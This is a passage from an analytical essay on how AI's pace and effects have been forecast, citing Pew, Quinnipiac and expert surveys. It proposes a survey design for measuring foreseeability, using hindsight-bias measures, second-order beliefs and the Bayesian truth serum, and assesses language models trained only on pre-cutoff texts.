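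Many respondents may never have had an expectation about AI's pace. In the same poll 19% said they knew hardly anything about AI, but only 4% gave no answer on its pace, so at least 15% of adults compared its progress with their expectations despite saying they knew so little. The question also doesn't specify when people held the expectation. Someone who revised her views after ChatGPT appeared could truthfully answer "about as fast" if she thinks of what she expected in 2024 and "faster" if she thinks of what she expected in 2021.

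A forecast question avoids these problems. In 2025 the polling firm Public First asked Americans whether they expected AGI, and just over 21% expected someone to build it before the end of the decade (*What does the public think about AI?*, 2025). Respondents surely differed about what AGI meant. Still, if it does arrive by 2030 and everyone then says it was obvious, as one side of the 2022 argument predicted, this poll will be evidence from before the event that about four in five Americans either didn't expect it or weren't sure.

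### The public and the experts

Groups differ more in their opinions about the effects of AI than in their opinions about its pace. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, all surveyed in the second half of 2024. In the surveys, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, while 15% of the experts and 35% of the public expected a negative effect.

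To find experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research, so Pew's experts are a broader group than the machine learning authors AI Impacts surveyed. The list had 8,377 people, and Pew e-mailed 7,933 of them. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025), the first invitations brought so few replies that Pew paused the survey until the academic year had started, rewrote the invitation and tested whether a $25 gift card would bring more replies. It then offered the card to everyone.

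About 13% of the experts Pew e-mailed completed the survey. The equivalent figure for the public is 3%, counting everyone who refused to join Pew's standing panel or later left it. The public sample is still more trustworthy, because Pew began with a random sample of addresses and could weight the answers to match the known make-up of the population. No one has reliable figures on the make-up of the AI profession, so Pew left the experts' answers unweighted and says they represent only those who replied.

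The 39-point gap between experts and the public seems very unlikely to be due entirely to which experts replied. If the experts who didn't reply were less positive about AI, the true figure for experts would be below 56%. But for it to fall to the public's 17%, only about 11% of those who didn't reply could have expected a positive effect.

The experts' sex matters more. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect. For the overall figure to be 56%, about three-quarters of the respondents must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would be about 50%, still far above the public's. Among American men in general, only 22% expected a positive effect.

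### What will happen, and whether it is good

People who disagree about whether AI will have a "positive effect" may expect different things, or they may expect the same things and value them differently. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* includes questions about what people expect and questions about how they judge it. The table sorts some of these questions by kind and includes two measures of worry from Pew's overview of the surveys.

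| Question | Kind of question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | What will happen | 64% | 39% |
| Fewer jobs for cashiers | What will happen | 73% | 73% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | What will happen | 33% | 62% |
| Fewer jobs for lawyers | What will happen | 23% | 38% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers | What will happen | 43% | 31% |
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | What will happen | 17% | 74% |
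| Positive effect on the economy | Mostly whether it is good | 21% | 69% |
| Positive effect on medical care | Mostly whether it is good | 44% | 84% |
| Positive effect on elections | Mostly whether it is good | 9% | 11% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | Whether it is good | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | Whether it is good | 57% | 37% |

The widest gap, 57 points, is over whether AI will make people more productive. Someone who doubts that it will has little reason to expect AI to help the economy, so much of the disagreement over whether AI will be good for the country probably comes from different predictions about its effects.

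Some of the disagreement remains even among people with the same expectations. If everyone who was highly concerned about job loss also expected fewer jobs, then among those expecting fewer jobs, about seven-eighths of the public (56/64) but under two-thirds of the experts (25/39) were highly concerned. This is only suggestive, because the real overlap between concern and expectation is unknown. Two of the experts Pew quotes illustrate the difference better. One looked forward to "further automation of code" although much of their own job was software engineering. The other expected truck drivers to be gone in 10 or 20 years and asked what society was going to do about them.

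On several questions, the public expected more from AI than the experts did. The public was more likely to expect overall job losses, and more likely to expect major harm to humans (35% against 20%). 40% of the public thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of the experts called this unlikely. Overall, the public expected AI to be powerful and harmful but not very useful, and the experts expected roughly the opposite.

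The answers on truck drivers are odd given the public's general pessimism about jobs. Perhaps this is because people have seen self-checkout machines replace cashiers but have never seen a driverless truck. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, holds a view closer to the experts'. He told the Los Angeles Times that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night, and that his main concern was the loss of jobs to AI, including his own.

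The experts and the public largely agree that AI will have a bad influence on elections and news. Among the experts, 61% expected it to harm elections, compared with 50% of the public.

### Forecasts about jobs

Expectations about jobs have since become more pessimistic. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities rose faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Generation Z was the most likely to expect this, at 81%, but white-collar and blue-collar workers hardly differed.

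The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT came out. It was still 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center. So for two years people's forecasts about jobs changed while their overall feelings about AI did not.

While 70% of all adults expected fewer job opportunities, only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Quinnipiac's researchers comment that people seem more willing to predict a tougher labour market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. That may be so, but the two answers are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in five, there would be fewer opportunities, but four in five workers would still be right to feel safe.

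Questions that weigh harm against good are harder to interpret. In the March poll, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite. But Gallup (2026) found that just 9% thought AI did more good than harm, because its respondents could also say that AI did equal amounts of each, and 52% did. A pollster can therefore greatly change the apparent balance of opinion by offering or omitting that option. Changes over time in the answers to a single question are more reliable. In Gallup's series, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

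In a YouGov poll, 54% of respondents agreed with a statement, adapted from OpenAI head Sam Altman, that AI will change jobs in the same way that new technologies have throughout history. This doesn't show that they expected AI to turn out well for workers, because they could have been thinking of the jobs that machines destroyed or of the jobs that replaced them. People also readily agree with statements that pollsters give them, and majorities in this poll agreed with four of the five statements, including two from the Pope.

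### People who work in technology

In Pew Research Center's expert survey, 63% of experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities.

University and company experts differed more when asked about the companies themselves. According to Pew Research Center, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. Company experts may know about precautions that outsiders can't see, or they may be biased toward their employers. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but self-interest is hard to dismiss because the gap appears mainly when people judge their own industry. One company expert, however, told Pew's interviewers that responsibility didn't play as large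 a part as it should in deciding what companies pursue and how quickly they release it.

These people are still not ordinary technology workers, because Pew's list excluded engineers who had never written a conference paper or given a talk, and "private company" includes banks and hospital chains as well as AI companies. Pew also didn't ask the experts whether AI was moving faster than they had expected.

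Sampling ordinary staff is difficult because a pollster needs a list of them, which their employer holds. If the company runs the survey itself, employees may doubt that their answers are anonymous, and managers can withhold results they dislike. An outside pollster can instead look for technology workers in a general panel, but only a handful of them will work at the leading AI companies. Under either method, owning shares in the company could influence workers' answers.

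### What an open letter can show

Over 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it was published in July 2026. The letter is strong evidence that some people inside those companies support pacing AI development, and it shows that concern is not limited to outsiders, but it doesn't show how common this support is.

The letter shows how many employees signed, but not how many could have. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 could have signed and 1,100 did, or 5.5%. The share who agreed with the letter could then be anything from about 5.5%, if everybody else disagreed, to 100%, if everybody else agreed but didn't sign. An employee might agree but not sign because she feared for her career, disliked a sentence in the text or never saw it. Another might sign mainly because his whole team had. People who disagree with a letter can't record that on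 it, so readers can't tell whether most employees opposed it or just hadn't got round to signing.

A much smaller random sample would be more informative about the average employee than the 1,100 signatures. If 100 people drawn at random from a complete staff list all answered a question about pacing, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. That is crude, but it is enough to distinguish 10% support from 50%, which the signatures cannot do.

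Like the polls on whether AI is "too fast", the letter shows what people think should happen. The signatories probably expected faster progress than their colleagues did, since someone who expected AI to stall would have had less reason to sign, but signing didn't require them to give a date or a probability. Even if AI transforms society by 2035, the letter would be no better evidence of what most staff expected than the quotations from executives at Mobile '92, though somebody may well cite it as proof that people at the AI companies saw the change coming.

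### Checking expectations against events

Most of these forecasts can't be checked yet. Pew's 2024 questions covered the following 20 years, so the forecasts run to 2044. The rise in the share of people expecting fewer jobs is a change in opinion and doesn't show that jobs have disappeared.

In Pew Research Center surveys, about 33% of American adults said in 2024 that they had ever used a chatbot, and 49% said in February 2026 that they used one, though the question wording changed in between. Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share who use AI to research topics they are curious about rose from 37% to 51% in under a year, but views of how much AI affects people's daily lives changed little. In March 2026, only 21% said it affected theirs "a lot". A forecast that AI would spread quickly would have been fairly accurate over that period, but not a forecast that most people would soon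 feel its effects strongly.

Since 2022, Ipsos has asked people whether AI products will profoundly change their daily lives in the next three to five years and whether they have done so in the past three to five, as a chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows. The 2022 forecasts were for 2025 to 2027, so later answers about the past provide a rough check on them. In 2026, an average of 54% of people across 32 countries said that AI products had already changed their lives, and 66% expected a greater impact in the next three to five years, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

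This test is weak, because the same people don't answer each year and each of them decides what counts as a change. The deadline also moves, so people who say "three to five years" every year will eventually be right. AI researchers similarly seemed to name the same waiting time whatever the year.

A few questions cover a shorter and more definite period. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 44% of voters said AI would increase income inequality over the next five years, 20% said it would decrease it, and 35% said it would make no difference. Official statistics will show by about 2031 whether inequality rose, but not whether AI was the reason, which is what the voters were predicting.

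## How to design a survey that measures foreseeability

Writing survey questions now would give researchers in 2040 much better evidence of whether people foresaw the technologies of the 2030s. Many of the polls on computers and AI lacked a clear deadline or a checkable outcome. A better survey would include both and have two rounds. In the first, people would estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes are still unknown. In the second, after the outcomes are known, the organisers would ask the same people to recall their estimates and compare their answers with the originals.

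### Events that may not happen

Each question needs to describe an event that a stranger could later mark as having happened or not. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave such minds a 4.5% chance of existing by 2025. The figure rose to 20% for 2030, to 40% for 2040 and to half for 2050, and it reached 65% for the end of the century. Although 2025 is over, nobody can score the forecasts for that year because there is no agreed test for subjective experience.

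A question about smart glasses, built like the rewritten 1982 question about home computers, would be easier to settle:

> What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that at least half of American adults will own smart glasses at the end of 2028? At the end of 2031? At the end of 2036?

The organisers would name both the household survey that decides the answer and a replacement in case that survey ends. They could also ask a random half of the respondents for years instead of probabilities, because that choice changed AI researchers' forecasts a lot.

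The survey should include technologies that may flop, such as smart glasses, because a list of successes can't show how often people predict a success that never comes. The organisers shouldn't pick the likely flops themselves, because their own expectations would shape the list. They could instead list every consumer technology that a few trade magazines covered in the past year and draw 40 at random.

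Even a list of 40 technologies is short. Suppose eight of them succeed and a pundit expected five of those eight to do so. Her hit rate is 63%, but if the eight are a random sample of successful technologies, the margin of error is about 34 points. Only a longer list would reduce that margin, however many people take part.

### Three lists of people

The survey should sample pundits, technology workers and the public separately, drawing each sample from a list. For the public, a list of home addresses will do. The organisers could define pundits as everyone who published at least five articles about technology in any of thirty named outlets during the previous year. This would miss people who only make podcasts, but readers would know whom the results describe. For technology workers, an outside polling organisation could ask companies for their staff directories, draw the names itself and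 keep the answers from the employers. Some companies would refuse, and the organisers would have to say which ones.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) shows how useful a defined population can be. The survey covered people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, who had written or co-written at least two papers in the field's main publications in the previous three years. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 such people, of whom 327, or about 5%, answered. They compared respondents with members of the field's professional association and found that Americans were overrepresented (58% of respondents but 35% of members) and people from Asia and the Pacific were underrepresented (8% of respondents but 26% of members).

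However, they mostly advertised the survey instead of drawing names at random, and 37% of respondents had heard about it on Twitter. Drawing a few hundred names from the list and following up with each person by letter and phone would probably have represented the field better.

Suppose 400 randomly chosen technology workers answer the question about smart glasses, and 100 of them give at least a 50% chance for 2031. The obviousness of the change among technology workers is then 25%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or about 4 percentage points.

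Comparing two groups takes more people than one might expect. To tell an obviousness of 25% among workers from 35% among pundits, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.10² ≈ 325

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A slightly more exact formula gives about 330. Distinguishing 25% from 30% would take about 1,250 people per group. At the NLP survey's 5% response rate, even 330 answers would require 6,600 invitations, more than the number of people in that population.

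### Giving some people the evidence

These answers would show only what people foresaw. To learn something about what they could have foreseen, the organisers could give a random quarter of each group a short dossier of price trends, sales figures, known technical obstacles and the best arguments on both sides, and pay them to read it before answering.

If 25% of the ordinary respondents and 70% of those with the dossier give smart glasses at least a 50% chance, and the glasses then succeed, more people could probably have foreseen the change than did. The organisers would also have to check the technologies that failed, because a dossier that makes people expect everything to succeed is not evidence that the successes were foreseeable. If neither group expects a change that happens, the change may have been unforeseeable, or the dossier may have left out the facts that mattered. Two teams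 with opposite expectations should therefore write the dossier together.

In 2036, the dossier would also serve as a dated selection of the evidence that people had in 2026.

### Keeping the answers

Economists already run an archive of this kind for their own research. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, people sign up, choose a study and predict its results. By June 2026 the site listed 76,313 predictions on 150 studies. Each study has an identification number and a closing date, so nobody can submit a forecast after the results come out. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) put their own analysis of the platform's forecasts up for prediction in *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, with a closing date of 8 August 2025.

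*Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts for the 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, and has results for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the programmes and treatments under study, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large. Someone who looked only at the size of the errors would have missed this second result. The same could happen with technologies, because people may be too optimistic about every invention and still be good at ranking them.

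The platform's forecasters are volunteers. Most social experiments also produce results in far less time than a new technology takes to reach half the population. A survey of technologies could copy the platform's identification numbers and closing dates, but it would need its own samples.

### Going back after the outcome

After 2036, the organisers would ask some of the original respondents to recall their forecasts, and ask a fresh sample what they would have said in 2026. Psychologists call these the memory and hypothetical designs and use them to study hindsight bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) used both designs and found the bias in each. It also found that people lowered their probabilities when they were told to judge in foresight after being told to judge in hindsight, so the second-round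 questions need careful wording.

A simple measure of hindsight bias is the share of the distance between the forecast and the outcome that people's recollections have covered:

h = (r − f) / (o − f)

Here f is the mean forecast, r is the mean forecast that people later recall or imagine, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The value of h is 0 if recollections are right on average and 1 if everyone remembers having been certain of what happened. It is negative if recollections have moved away from the outcome.

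In an invented example, the mean forecast for an event is 30%, and the event happens. The original respondents recall having forecast 45% on average, and people in the fresh sample think they would have said 60%.

| Group | Calculation | h |
|---|---|---|
| Original respondents | (0.45 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) | 0.21 |
| Fresh sample | (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) | 0.43 |

If the event had not happened and the original respondents recalled 20%, h would be (0.20 − 0.30) / (0 − 0.30) = 0.33, which is still positive because their recollections moved towards the outcome.

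The 45% in the example has two possible explanations. Every respondent may have shifted by 15 points, or half may have remembered their forecasts perfectly while the rest had forgotten theirs and gave the same 60% as the fresh sample. The average is the same in both cases, so the organisers need to match each recollection to the same person's forecast.

Dividing by o − f adjusts for how far the forecast was from the outcome. Roese and Vohs give the example of a voter who thinks in the summer of 2008 that Barack Obama has a 60% chance of winning and later remembers thinking it was at least 80%. If the voter remembers 80%, h is 0.5. A voter who forecast 20% and remembered 40% would also be off by 20 points, but h would be 0.25.

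The division exaggerates small shifts when the forecast was already close to the outcome. Someone who moves from 96% to 98% also gets an h of 0.5, though a two-point shift could be a writing error. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a score that simply subtracts the original confidence from the recalled confidence, with the sign depending on whether the person's answer was right. Organisers should report this difference too. They also shouldn't expect h to be constant, since the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the Nixon forecasts imply an h of about 0.5 for students who had said 20% and about 0.2 for those who had said 80%.

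Some recollections would drift even if nobody learned the outcome. To account for this, psychologists ask people to recall some of their answers after seeing the correct ones and others without seeing them (Pohl et al., 2018). Normally only recollections made after seeing the correct answer move systematically towards it. In a technology survey, forecasts of events with later deadlines could serve as the comparison. If people recalled those forecasts as 5 points higher than they were, perhaps only 10 of the 15 points in the example would be due to the outcome, and h would fall from 0.21 to 0.14.

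The second round should also ask separately how foreseeable the event seemed. In the experiment in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's recollections of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards the outcome, but their ratings of how foreseeable it was fell by 12.6 points. A researcher who asked only one of these questions would have reported either hindsight bias or its reverse, depending on the question.

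### What people think other people expect

A *second-order belief* is a respondent's estimate of what other people believe. Suppose 70% of the staff at an AI company privately give some breakthrough at least a 50% chance, but the average employee thinks only 30% of their colleagues do. After the breakthrough, employees may sincerely but wrongly say that hardly anyone expected it. To detect this error, the organisers would ask each respondent what percentage of the group will give the breakthrough at least a 50% chance.

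Michael and colleagues did something similar in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. For each statement, they asked respondents whether they agreed and then what share of the field would agree, with answer options in bands of 20 percentage points.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
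| Researchers should make more use of insights from other relevant sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The survey's largest gap between perceived and actual opinion was over scaling. Anyone who judged the field by its conversation in 2022 would have thought that nearly half its members believed bigger models could solve everything, when only one in six did.

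Some of these gaps may be due to ignorance rather than a mistaken impression. People with no idea what their colleagues think will spread their guesses over all the bands and average about 50%, which is close to the average guess in three of the four rows. An accurate guess about an evenly divided field is therefore weak evidence that respondents know their colleagues' views. Respondents guessed well on whether AGI should be an important concern (58% agreed) and on whether recent work was a significant step towards it (57%), but people guessing at random would have done fairly well too.

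On other sciences, only 11% of respondents expected agreement to be as high as it was. Random guessing among the five bands would have put 20% in the right one, so ignorance can't explain the result. Confidence wasn't a sign of accuracy. The 5% of respondents who felt completely confident about their colleagues' views had the largest average error of any group, though the differences between groups were mostly too small to mean much.

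In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked their experts to guess the median answer that others in the same field would give to the question about digital minds by 2040.

| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
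| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The philosophers and scientists guessed their peers' views accurately, but the AI experts typically thought their peers were much more doubtful than they really were. The AI experts' median estimate for digital minds by 2040 was 50%, so at least half of them gave it an even chance or better. At a threshold of 50%, the obviousness of the change was therefore at least 50% in this small group. Of the gaps that Caviola and Saad could test, only the one between the AI experts' own estimates and their guesses about their peers was statistically significant.

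They suggest several explanations. Each expert may have believed he or she knew something the others didn't, or people may keep quiet about short timelines for fear of seeming foolish. The experts may also have judged their profession correctly but misjudged who would answer the survey, if colleagues who take digital minds seriously were more likely to accept the invitation. Inviting experts at random and getting most of them to reply would help distinguish this last explanation from the others.

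### Rewarding honest answers

A respondent who expects to wait ten years for a score has little reason to think hard, and an employee may prefer the answer that her company would like. Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* is a way to reward honesty without waiting for the outcome. As Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, explains, it gives high scores to answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. The score for an answer is

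ln(actual share / predicted share)

Prelec takes the geometric mean of the predictions as the predicted share, and adds a second score for predicting the other answers accurately.

The results on scaling give a rough example, using the ordinary average of the guesses. Disagreement was much more common than predicted, so it scores ln(83/53) = 0.45. Agreement scores ln(17/47) = −1.02. An answer that most people reject can also score well. If 25% of workers expect a change and the group predicted that 15% would, expecting it scores ln(25/15) = 0.51.

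The method encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. A worker who expects smart glasses to succeed will tend to think this view is more common than her doubtful colleagues suppose. She therefore expects it to turn out surprisingly common, and does best by stating it, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

This argument needs strong assumptions. According to *Collective Revelation*, results of this type assume that independent random events determine people's beliefs and that everyone knows how those events are distributed. These assumptions don't fit well for workers who share an office and read the same news. Lehmann (2024), who reviewed the truth serum and its successors, suggests that simple and intuitive mechanisms may be easier to test and apply. That seems right for a telephone poll, where an interviewer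 would struggle to explain a logarithmic scoring rule.

Caviola and Saad used a simpler incentive, basing part of their experts' pay on how well they predicted their peers' answers. This rewards experts for knowing their profession, but not for giving an honest forecast of their own. The truth serum doesn't reward being right either. It would have favoured those who disagreed about scaling in 2022 whether or not scaling eventually solves every problem in the field. For events with a deadline in the next year or two, paying people according to their Brier scores is simpler and also rewards accuracy.

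### Unnamed inventions, lost panel members and long waits

Like the RAND panels, this survey can't cover inventions that nobody has thought of, and the organisers can only partly solve this problem. One way is to ask about what people will do instead of about the device. In 1982, a question about the share of households that would shop from home would have covered both videotex and the internet. Another way is to begin with an open question, such as what will most change daily life by 2036, before respondents see the list. The share who mention smart glasses unprompted would show how many already had them in mind.

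People also leave panels. If 400 workers join and 8% of those remaining drop out each year, only 174 will be left after ten years. Keeping 330 would mean starting with about 760. Dropouts distort h if the organisers compare the recollections of those who stayed with the forecasts of everyone who joined. Suppose the whole panel's original mean forecast was 30%, but the optimists, whose mean was 40%, are the ones who stay. Even if they remember their forecasts perfectly, comparing their 40% with the panel's 30% gives an h of 0.14. The organisers can avoid this error by comparing each person's recollection with that person's own forecast.

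A fresh sample has no dropouts, but the population it is drawn from changes, because many technology workers in 2036 will have been at school in 2026. A fair comparison would include only people who already worked in technology in 2026 and didn't take part in the first round.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. A headline that most AI engineers expect smart glasses to fail might persuade investors to stop funding them. To prevent this, the organisers could keep the results secret until the deadline and publish only a digital fingerprint of the answers, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. But secrecy would make the survey useless to people who need forecasts now, and a single survey about glasses is unlikely to affect the market. The problem is more serious for AI, where governments and companies pay attention to expert forecasts. Even there, it affects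 the scoring more than the measurement of obviousness. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the forecasters' Brier scores get worse, but researchers can still see what they expected when they answered.

The long wait for outcomes is the hardest problem to solve. Including early deadlines helps, because forecasts for 2028 would show within two years whether a group tends to expect change too soon or too late. But a group can be right about 2028 and wrong about 2036, especially if a technology stalls or suddenly takes off. Organisers can base payments on peer predictions instead of the outcome, but they can't use those predictions to find out what the outcome will be.

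### Old polls and share prices

Nobody ran this survey in 1990, so anyone studying computers or mobile phones must look for substitutes. The best are the few archived polls that included forecast questions with deadlines.

Researchers have also used language models to fill gaps in old polls. In *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), a model predicted Americans' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of public opinion, for years when the survey hadn't asked a particular question. Its predictions roughly tracked separate polls from those years on several subjects, including confidence in Congress and couples living together before marriage. But these are attitudes, which tend to change gradually. If a model estimated what people in 1990 expected of the internet, it could easily produce expectations that nobody held, because it had learned from later text how the internet turned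 out.

*Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) adapted language models to online news, television or radio and used them to predict answers to polls about Covid-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were more accurate for people who followed the media closely. Researchers could try the same with newspapers from 1993, though the results would probably lean towards the views of the enthusiasts who featured heavily in those newspapers.

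Share prices have the advantage that investors risked money when setting them. But a price reflects the expected profits of one company, and turning it into a probability requires knowing what investors thought the shares would be worth in each outcome, which nobody recorded. Suppose a phone maker's shares would be worth $100 if mobile phones became common and $20 if they did not. Ignoring interest and risk, a price of $40 implies a 25% chance of success, since 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40. If investors thought success would make the shares worth only $60, because competitors would take most of the market, the same price implies a 50% chance. Prices also give more weight to people with more money, so they can't show what fraction of any group expected the change.

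### Language models trained only on old texts

A newer idea is to train a language model only on texts from before a certain date and ask it about the future. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1990 is not an adequate substitute. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports no evidence that this kind of prompting produced convincing results. Modern models have since become better at imitating old prose. In *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well models represent the past, one recent general-purpose model missed the right period by 6.6 years, compared with 12.6 years for a conversational model trained on old texts. But imitating a period's style doesn't remove what a model has learned about later events.

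The best-known model trained on old texts is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. To see how well it anticipated the future, they gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and calculated how surprising it found each one:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

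Average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Average surprise may not measure foreseeability, so this pattern does not necessarily mean that the post-war decades were the hardest to foresee.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a model trained on classical Chinese texts from before 1840, gives a good reason not to treat a model's surprise as a direct measure of foreseeability. Surprise at the events of a given year depends on how much of that year's record was in the training texts. The Chinese model's surprise began to rise before 1840 because the court chronicles that made up most of its material on the period ended in 1820, not because events became less foreseeable that year.

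Surprise can also come from wording. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses a related measure to identify unexpected scientific papers published after a model's training ended. In one example, the model gave the first part of the phrase "distortions-sensitive" a probability of about two in a million. Such a low probability may reflect an unexpected discovery or just unusual wording.

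A better test would give a model pairs of statements that differ only in the outcome, such as "by 2000 most homes have a computer" and "by 2000 few homes have a computer", and compare their probabilities. It would include technologies that failed as well as ones that succeeded. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions this sort of forecasting from the past as a possible future use of its model, which was trained on texts from 1700 to 1913.

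The existing models have two weaknesses for this purpose: later information gets into their training texts, and they have poor recall of their own past. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany leaked into talkie. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into Luo and colleagues' model, because some library records date every volume of a long-running journal to its first issue, so later volumes passed the filter. In Luo and colleagues' tests, leakage appeared for under 1% of later events in every model. But when asked about events from before its cutoff, their better conversational version gave the right year and correct details for only 6.2%, and talkie's for 34.5%. A model with such poor recall may reveal few leaked facts even if its training texts contained many.

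The other weakness is the selection of texts. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of Luo and colleagues' material, so the model mostly reflects how people who wrote books in English saw the world in 1913. It can't show what a factory worker expected. Even an excellent model could not measure how obvious a development was, because the probability it gives is not the share of any group that expected the development.

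If a language model trained only on texts up to 1980, with no leakage from later years, gave home computers a high probability of success and the period's flops a low one, the evidence for the change must have been in those texts. A failure would be much weaker evidence that the change was unforeseeable, since the model might be too weak to draw the conclusion. Levine and colleagues chose 1930 as their cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to that year. Copyright makes a good model with a 1980 cutoff harder to build. Luo and colleagues mention other models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, mostly for use in finance. Those cutoffs are too late to test the home computer, but early enough to test the smartphone and ChatGPT.
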